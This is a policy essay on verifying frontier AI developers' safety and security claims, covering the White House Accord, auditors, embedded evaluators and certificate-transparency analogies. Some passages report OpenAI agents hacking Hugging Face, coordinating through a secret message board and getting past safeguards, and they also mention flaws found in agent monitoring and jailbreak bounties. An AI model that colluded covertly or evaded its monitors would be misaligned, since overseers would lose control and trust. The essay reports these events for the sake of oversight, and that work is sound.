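The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves most of the checking to the companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The heads of other technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft lets CAISSI test its models but has not made the Accord's promises.

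The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives the wording of the Accord's four layers of control. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and accepted target dates.

| Layer | What each company promises | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and keep them from entering technical systems in unintended ways | Process announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
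| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | First meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

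The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle minimum standards. An auditor who starts in early January may have only the company's own description of its controls to work from, and could then check whether the controls match the description but not whether they are good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a single test method. Each company can choose its own auditor.

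The signatories have promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination on the pace of development. So far, the government has only brought the companies together and got them to accept deadlines. No law requires companies to meet those deadlines, and the Accord suggests only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

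### Dangerous models and unguarded weights

Testing what a model can do shows how much harm its theft could cause, and therefore how much protection its weights deserve. But an evaluator can't learn whether the weights have that protection by putting questions to the model, because its capabilities don't depend on how well the company protects it.

One American policy deals directly with company security. In National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, issued on 5 June 2026, the president directed the defence and energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure its data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service writes that this could include joint testing and technical support. The policy is close to the knowledge-sharing partnership that Gekker and colleagues describe, but it does not direct agencies to certify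 companies.

The table below applies each arrangement to the claim that no single employee can copy a developer's weights.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Could it expose a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 review | A model's hacking ability | No |
| CAISSI and the UK institute | Mainly a model's capabilities and safeguards | Not in an ordinary model test |
| Gold Eagle | Flaws in software that many organisations use | Only by chance, if a flaw affects the system that guards the weights |
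| Memorandum-11 | Security of data centres and AI technologies | Yes, if joint tests cover staff access |
| The Accord | Controls on how models behave | Only if the company includes staff access in the audit |

The Accord's promise to keep models out of other people's systems falls within AI security, but none of its four layers mentions theft of the weights. A company could pass an audit of everything the Accord lists even if a single engineer could steal its best model.

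### Belfield's allied project

A government that helped build a model would not need to ask for access to it. In *Domestic Frontier AI Regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025), AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training runs in a joint megaproject with companies. Belfield argues that this could be more secure and more legitimate than development by large technology companies or by one state alone.

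If allied governments owned part of an AI project, they could build in security from the beginning, as governments could in older defence projects. They could also pool intelligence about attackers. But they would then be checking a project they partly owned, and a government that had staked its prestige on the project might be slow to admit a breach.

The proposal is also only partly voluntary. Belfield combines the project with national regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries without certified rules. The main reason to join any of these would be access to the chips. The British and American testing agreements give governments no comparable leverage over developers, which is why they were much easier to set up.

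### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework for reviewing models, but it did not disclose the document, the test measures or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

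Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September, according to its own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the administration withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages that included the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that examined the letter and the list of records, had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

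The administration argues that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret for national security. This is persuasive for the benchmark, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape designation, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worry American agencies most. The government also says that the lists of trusted partners derive from confidential customer lists. Companies might stop volunteering such lists if rivals could read them, which is much the same reasoning that protected INPO's reports in 1992.

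The whole framework doesn't seem to need the same secrecy as the test questions. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* defended keeping even unclassified material from the public. The October letter then cited national security as one ground for withholding the framework. The government could presumably publish who may take part, what agencies may do with a model and how they choose partners without revealing any test questions. Tech Policy Press compares the framework with the regulation of medicines and vehicles, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts can later review the records.

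Secrecy also limits what the partnership can prove to outsiders. If a participating developer's model later causes harm, they cannot tell whether the tests were poor, the review was incomplete or the developer skipped it. The government may learn far more about the developer's models, but customers and the public have to trust the government's word as well as the developer's.

### Who should judge the models

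The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the NSA has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The order gives the Treasury and CISA a role in building the benchmark and requires the NSA's director to consult other officials. But those partners may not be much of a check. The Treasury does not specialize in computer attacks, and the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

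Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that few other bodies know as much as the NSA about what a state attacker can do. An agency with less expertise would make the decision more independently but probably less accurately.

To keep the expertise while separating the two jobs, the Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for government under long-term sponsoring agreements. The agreements restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on fees from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure facilities and staff who have worked with the agencies concerned.

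Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a power company could then see whether it qualified and challenge a refusal. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, and time is scarce in a review of at most 30 days.

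Research centres of this kind would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. An assessor under another department would be more independent of the NSA. The Federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre that would serve the Commerce Department and could compete with industry for staff. Either kind of centre would mainly improve model testing. To learn whether a developer's weights were secure, the government would have to give the assessors a second task and persuade developers to let them in.

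Developers may not feel entirely free to refuse a partnership with the government, which buys their products, controls their exports and can create other difficulties for them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Allen argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products, although his organisation is suing to see the framework and the order disclaims any such power. Such pressure could give a voluntary partnership some of the enforcement that industry bodies lack. But a developer cannot know in advance what conduct will provoke it, and a company that expects to be harmed by what it discloses has good reason to show the government less.

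## The case for independent auditors

A bank that wants to build on a frontier model can ask the developer whether its security is sound, or a government agency that has worked with the developer. But the developer has a product to sell, and the agency may have to keep what it learned secret. Supporters of independent auditing want outside specialists to examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion that the bank could use, as accountants already do for company finances.

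*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a profession could look like for AI. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The paper proposes that auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. An audit would cover theft of models and user data, along with misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as addiction.

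Brundage and colleagues argue that developers can't replace audits by publishing more, because many security details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Developers' own safety teams have the access and the expertise, but managers can press them to narrow a review or sign it off before a launch date. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone would have enough experts or move fast enough. An auditor with several clients would also know things that no developer's staff could. For example, she might see that one company's approval system is weaker than its rivals' and recommend a fix that worked elsewhere.

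Audits could also reward careful developers. When customers can't check security claims, a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one while spending far less on security. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to help a developer win contracts, especially with governments and regulated industries. As with voluntary certificates, though, developers that expect to fail can decline to be audited, which leaves the public exposed to the risks they create.

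The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organisations that assess AI developers and could gain from more demand for audits. But support for auditing extends beyond them. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked auditing protocols for AI companies seventh in importance.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments create demand for outside checkers. Governments would decide what regulation must achieve and then require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private providers.

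A government might, for instance, require that no single employee be able to remove a model's weights. One private regulator might enforce this through surprise inspections, and another through software that monitors the storage system. The developer would have to use a regulator but could choose which one. The government would supervise the regulators and could bar any whose clients kept failing to meet the requirement.

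The government sets the outcome, so this is not self-regulation, and it isn't fully voluntary either. Hadfield and Clark hope that a market would attract money and talent to regulating AI. They note that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and long an advocate of leaving AI regulation to industry, has backed a market in AI testing companies.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, and a government would find it hard to prevent this by comparing regulators' results in security. If a food regulator is lax, people fall ill and doctors notice. Thefts of model weights are rare, and the victim may not discover one for years, so a lax security regulator could have a perfect record for a long time. To find out which regulators do good work, the government would have to attack some of their clients' systems or hire someone else to do it. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory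 markets won't work in all circumstances.

### How a security audit would run

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to test its claim that no single employee can copy its model weights. When they discuss the scope, the developer offers its best-known model, which sits on its best-protected servers. The auditor asks to include research copies, unreleased models and copies in customers' data centres, because an engineer could steal any of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company.

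The auditor then takes her criteria from the developer's own security policy, which requires two people to approve every export of weights. She adds the measures that RAND lists for SL3, since the claim concerns insiders. She also chooses the tests, since a developer that picked them could leave out the ones it expected to fail.

She then reads the access rules, the list of accounts that can reach the storage, and reports of past incidents. In interviews, she asks a researcher who often moves weights what happens when the second approver is asleep. The researcher says that a colleague on the night shift approves such requests in batches without reading them, which the documents didn't mention.

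The storage system logged 40,000 reads of the weights in the past year. The auditor draws 300 at random and checks that each has a valid approval. If staff bypassed the approval step one time in a hundred, she would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they bypassed it one time in a thousand, the chance would be about 26 per cent. A sample with no violations is therefore good evidence that bypassing is not widespread, but weak evidence against a single theft. The logs may also miss some ways of reaching the weights, so she compares them with records of traffic leaving the servers.

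A penetration tester, a specialist who attacks a system with its owner's consent, then gets an ordinary researcher's account and tries to take a dummy file as large as the real weights. The tester finds that a backup program can read the storage without anyone's approval, and that any researcher can instruct the program. One person could therefore have copied the weights, so the claim is false.

The auditor sends the developer her draft findings. The developer may correct factual errors but not soften the conclusion. The developer then restricts the backup program and stops the batch approvals, and the tester tries again and fails. The board receives the full report. The public gets a summary of the scope, the methods, the conclusion and anything the auditor couldn't examine, without details that would help a thief. If the developer had refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues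 would want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The summary should also list changes that would make it out of date, such as a move to a new storage system. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major changes and incidents when they happen, and using automated monitoring for the fastest-changing systems.

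### What each assurance level would tell a reader

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Unlike RAND's security levels, AALs do not rate the security itself, so a very thorough audit could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is terrible.

The table applies the four levels to the claim about the weights. The costs are the authors' loose estimates.

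| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to one system through its programming interface, written statements, some interviews | The auditor found no glaring fault in the developer's account of its controls | The account may not match what staff do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sampled logs, staff from several departments | Two-person approval worked in the places examined | Other systems may lack it, or the developer may be hiding something | $1 million or more |
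| AAL-3, high | Several years; authority to examine any system or decision | The control works across the company, and auditors would probably notice if it stopped | The developer may have corrupted the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | The claim holds even if the developer is trying hard to cheat | Someone may have invented an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

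The audit in the example would come close to AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit would hardly have tested the claim, because at that level the auditor mostly examines how the model behaves and largely takes the company's statements at face value. Some other industries wouldn't call AAL-1 work an audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with large investments soon. They think AAL-4 may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

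These audits are all inexpensive compared with the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example. Access is harder to obtain than funding. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

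### Outside investigators at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, has gained considerably more access to AI companies' models. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation or any right to tell outsiders what it found. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

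The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a different kind of outside review, an investigation after the event. OpenAI let in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

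Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page report with the outside investigators' 91-page report, which concentrates on how the agents used a secret message board to work together. Fortune says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, but Redwood Research's copy of the investigators' report gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the investigators didn't examine how OpenAI responded after 13 July.

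METR and Redwood's review was also limited in scope. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they assessed the agents' behaviour, while OpenAI itself investigated why its safeguards had failed and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The independent report therefore covers a good deal of what the agents did and how they reasoned, but readers depend mostly on OpenAI and advisers it chose for an account of the security failure that let the agents out.

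OpenAI could redact the outside investigators' report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. This assurance is useful because readers who see only the published pages can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the argument. A commenter on the report's page on the web forum LessWrong still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

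Another review at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators weren't free to say if it had. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

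METR wants root cause investigations of AI incidents to become routine. It has asked developers to log cases of agents misbehaving and to look for the causes of the most serious ones in training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it.

### The promise of employee-level access

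An embedded evaluator stays inside the company instead of arriving after an incident. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same pledge. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

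Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. That would protect secrets but reduce auditors' ability to compare companies.

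Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess.

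METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to the September pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may request redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

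METR may also tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

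A review from May gives some reason to expect METR to use this freedom. In it, METR (2026) wrote that the part of an Anthropic risk report on the dangers of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had read too much into a small staff survey. METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on developers for access.

But six people can't cover much of a company as large as Anthropic. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that big banks have whole teams of examiners and processes that have been examined for decades. He expects the six to use most of their capacity to keep up with internal documents.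 METR's access in some ways resembles AAL-2 or even AAL-3, but with so few staff, METR could reach conclusions of that standard only about the parts of the company it had time to study.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms.

| Assessor | Main question | Terms |
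|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | METR sets priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
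| Goodfire | What can the internal workings of models reveal during training? | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms show how a developer can limit a report without editing it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Under these terms, the auditor in the earlier example could not have published the researcher's remark about batch approvals without the developer's confirmation unless she found the same fault in the logs.

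OpenAI says assessors will see some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Thezvi welcomes the work but says it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain staff, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also call the agreements a retreat from the pledge.

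Two of the three employees OpenAI dismissed believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell auditors. If staff give only rehearsed answers, auditors lose one of their best ways to find out how people really work.

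ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. These assessors may well satisfy the Accord's auditor requirement, but their announced projects cover how models behave and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them, and none would test whether a single employee could copy the weights.

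## The case for open communities of researchers and volunteers

Anyone with an internet connection can start probing a public product at any time, while an auditor has to wait for a developer to hire her and sees only what her contract covers. Supporters of open checking think this freedom makes up for much of the access outsiders lack. Outsiders are numerous and cost little, they try things a hired team wouldn't think of, and the company can't choose which of them examine its product.

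Suppose a hired team has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, while each of 200 outsiders has only a 2 per cent chance. If the outsiders search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). But 200 people who all try the same well-known tricks may do little better than one, and adding more people doesn't help if they can't access the system.

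The best working example comes from the web, where researchers and browser makers keep watch over the companies that vouch for websites' identities.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

When you connect to your bank, your browser has to check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not to an eavesdropper. A certificate authority vouches for this by signing a certificate that ties the key to the bank's web address. Laurie points out in *Certificate Transparency* that browsers trust several hundred authorities, and that any of them can vouch for any address. An attacker therefore needs to break into only one of them.

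In 2011 someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered the network on 17 June, reached the servers that issue certificates on 1 July, and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed nine days later, when staff repaired a routine check that had stopped working. It cancelled the false certificates it could find, brought in a security firm, and believed by the end of July that it had contained the damage. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities.

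DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered Google's addresses. For weeks an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The attack came to light on 28 August because a Gmail user asked on a Google help forum about a warning in his browser. Chrome showed the warning because it had an extra built-in check for Google's certificates. Most other websites didn't have this protection.

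The Dutch government and the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Dutch government services had also relied on its certificates, and Laurie writes that for a time people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars or clear customs electronically. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not establish the full number, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which the company kept on servers the intruder controlled.

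### How a public log works

Laurie, an engineer at Google, accepted that nobody could make every authority secure. He wanted to make it impossible to use a false certificate without leaving a public trace. The resulting system, also called Certificate Transparency, works like this for a bank that needs a new certificate, according to the project's website, Certificate Transparency:

1. The authority checks that the bank controls its web address. It then prepares a draft certificate, which browsers won't accept, and sends it to several public logs.
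2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate. Chrome and Safari require timestamps from at least two logs.
4. Programs called monitors keep reading the logs. Anyone can run one, and the bank can subscribe to alerts about its own address.
5. If the bank sees a certificate it never ordered, it complains to the authority and, if necessary, to the browser makers.

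The timestamp is a compromise. Laurie's team first wanted each certificate to carry full proof that it was already in a log, but authorities refused to wait the hours or even days this might take during an outage.

If this system had existed in 2011, Chrome would have rejected the false Google certificate unless the intruder logged it, and Google could have seen a logged certificate in about a day. Instead, the public learned of the attack seven weeks after the first false certificate. The logs wouldn't have stopped DigiNotar's servers from issuing the certificate, and an attacker could still have used it until somebody reacted.

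### Proving that an entry is there

A log would be worth little if its operator could quietly delete an entry. The protection against this is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from any piece of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. The technical standard, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. Here is one with eight entries:

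```
                root
             /        \
          A              B
        /   \          /   \
       C     D        E     F
      / \   / \      / \   / \
     1   2 3   4    5   6 7   8
```

The log first hashes each entry, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With ‖ meaning "joined end to end", the two rules are:

- hash of an entry = HASH(0 ‖ entry)
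- hash of a branch = HASH(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The 0 and the 1 prevent anyone from passing off a branch as an entry. The log's operator signs the root, so it can't later deny having published it.

To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes of entry 5, branch F and branch A. The checker hashes entry 6 herself and combines it with the hash of entry 5 to get E. She then combines E with F to get B, and A with B to get the root. If her result matches the signed root, she knows that entry 6 is in the log without having seen the other seven entries.

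Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with n entries therefore needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is 20 hashes for a million entries, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and 30 for a billion. At the common size of 32 bytes per hash, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log held entries 1 to 4 yesterday, so its root was A. Today the operator supplies B, and anyone who kept A can combine it with B and compare the result with today's root. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, the two would not match. The standard limits this kind of proof to log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one.

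The mathematics doesn't remove every need for trust. Under the standard, which Laurie co-wrote, users still have to treat each log as a trusted third party, because a dishonest operator could show browsers one version of the log and monitors another. Laurie's earlier article was less cautious, claiming that nobody has to trust a log because anyone can check it. According to an MIT guide to the system, showing different versions matters because a browser checks only the certificates it receives and relies on monitors to spot false ones in the same log. Requiring two logs helps, since an attacker would have to corrupt both.

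### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, with more than 30 per cent of valid certificates in early 2015. On 19 January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, published an analysis of the public logs. He had found about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, and many of the certificates had words like "test" or "example" in the name. Symantec's account, *Issue T*, traces 127 of them to CrossCert, a Korean partner whose managers had overridden the warnings in Symantec's software.

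CrossCert had passed an audit, but its auditor, Ernst & Young's Korean firm, had left some of CrossCert's issuing systems out of the sample to save money and had not disclosed this in its report. Even a complete audit would have missed the 127 certificates, because CrossCert issued all of them before or after the year under review. Ayer could search everything in the logs, with no company budget or fixed period to limit him.

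Google's investigation then raised the count from 127 to at least 30,000 certificates, according to the proposal Google published that March. Symantec maintained that the further problems at CrossCert were mainly poor record-keeping. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that audits for 2015 had already reported unauthorised employees who could issue certificates, and logs that nobody reviewed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had raised no objection at the time. Ayer's contribution was therefore partly to draw public attention to a company whose weaknesses were already documented.

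Removing such a large authority overnight would have broken a large part of the web, so Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out two stages, in April and October 2018, the second 21 months after Ayer's post. Symantec decided to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Many website owners had to replace certificates although they had done nothing wrong, and some complained bitterly in Google's public discussion.

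A later removal relied on another kind of openness, public incident reports. Google (2024) withdrew Chrome's trust from the certificate authority Entrust after several years of these reports had shown a pattern of poor conduct.

The system works less well when nobody reads the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, made the case public that September, when three were still valid. Despite its expertise, Cloudflare had overlooked the public entries for months. ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services* explains that the company's monitoring did not properly cover certificates for bare numerical addresses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of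 multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did.

### Disclosure, CVE and bounties

Most security flaws don't appear in a log, so somebody has to report them. A researcher who publishes a flaw immediately helps attackers, but if she tells only the maker, the maker may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which she tells the maker privately, they agree on a deadline, and she publishes once a fix is available or the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

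The CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that researchers, software makers and customers can tell they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE has run it since 1999 with American government money, which nearly ran out in 2025. CVE-2014-0160, for example, is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. Two teams found it independently in 2014, which supports the case for letting many people inspect code, although the faulty code had been public for two years by then.

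A bug bounty pays people who report valid flaws. In 2016 the Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its public websites, and they found 138 valid flaws. The exercise cost about $150,000, and Defense Secretary Ash Carter estimated that a conventional outside audit would have cost more than $1 million. However, the exercise covered only websites the public could already reach. A company that runs a bounty also has to pay staff to sort valid reports from invalid ones, and machine-written reports now make this harder.

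Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes bounties for jailbreaks. In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype safeguard, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every forbidden question in the test. Anthropic then put a revised version online for a week. Four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the revised safeguard refused fewer harmless requests and may have been easier to beat. But the public test found a weakness in a system Anthropic had already improved.

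### Open communities in AI

AI has counterparts to most of these institutions, though they are younger and have less influence. The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects reports of harm from AI systems. Its editors work mostly from press coverage, so a theft that a developer keeps quiet won't appear in it. MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems, arranged by the attacker's aims, from gathering information about a target to stealing from it or damaging it. Testers can use it as a list of attacks to try.

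At the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people attacked language models from eight developers and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Even this very public test depended on the developers agreeing to take part. A year later, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes how a panel paid for reports that showed a need to correct the model's documentation. This was closer to ordinary vulnerability disclosure, because somebody had to judge each report and act on it.

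Volunteers also write guidance. The OWASP AI Exchange, part of a long-established software security community, publishes an open catalogue of threats to AI systems and defences against them. Its founder, Rob van der Veer, also co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act, so ideas from the open project can make their way into law.

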